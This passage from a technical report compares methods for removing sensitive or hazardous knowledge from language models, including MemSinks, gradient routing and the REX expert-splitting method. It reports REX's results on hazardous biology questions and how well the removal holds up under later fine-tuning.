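Developers have to prepare for this kind of removal before training. MemSinks needs a way to recognise repeated documents, and gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM need labels for at least part of the unwanted text. If the developer has a complete list of email addresses to remove, deleting them from the training data is simpler and safer. Marking neurons in advance makes more sense when the labels miss some of the unwanted text, when repeated text improves the model, or when some users should still have the full model.

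None of these methods helps with an ordinary model that is already in use. Deleting the sinks from a MemSinks model weakens its memory of all repeated passages, including those nobody had identified in advance, which gives some protection if a passage is later found to be sensitive. A model trained so that its knowledge of biology can be removed does not have this protection if it turns out to leak someone's address.

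Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, present REX, a method that tries to move hazardous content into removable parts of a model after ordinary training. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. REX copies the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does. Among the experts, further training on hazardous text changes only the copies, and further training on ordinary text changes only the originals. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

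On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this left accuracy on hazardous biology questions at 32.4 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original model and 25 per cent for guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised accuracy to 42.8 per cent, whereas with RMU alone it rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent. REX still needs a large collection of text on the topic to be removed, and Jin and colleagues tested it on biology and cybersecurity, not on individual passages or personal records.
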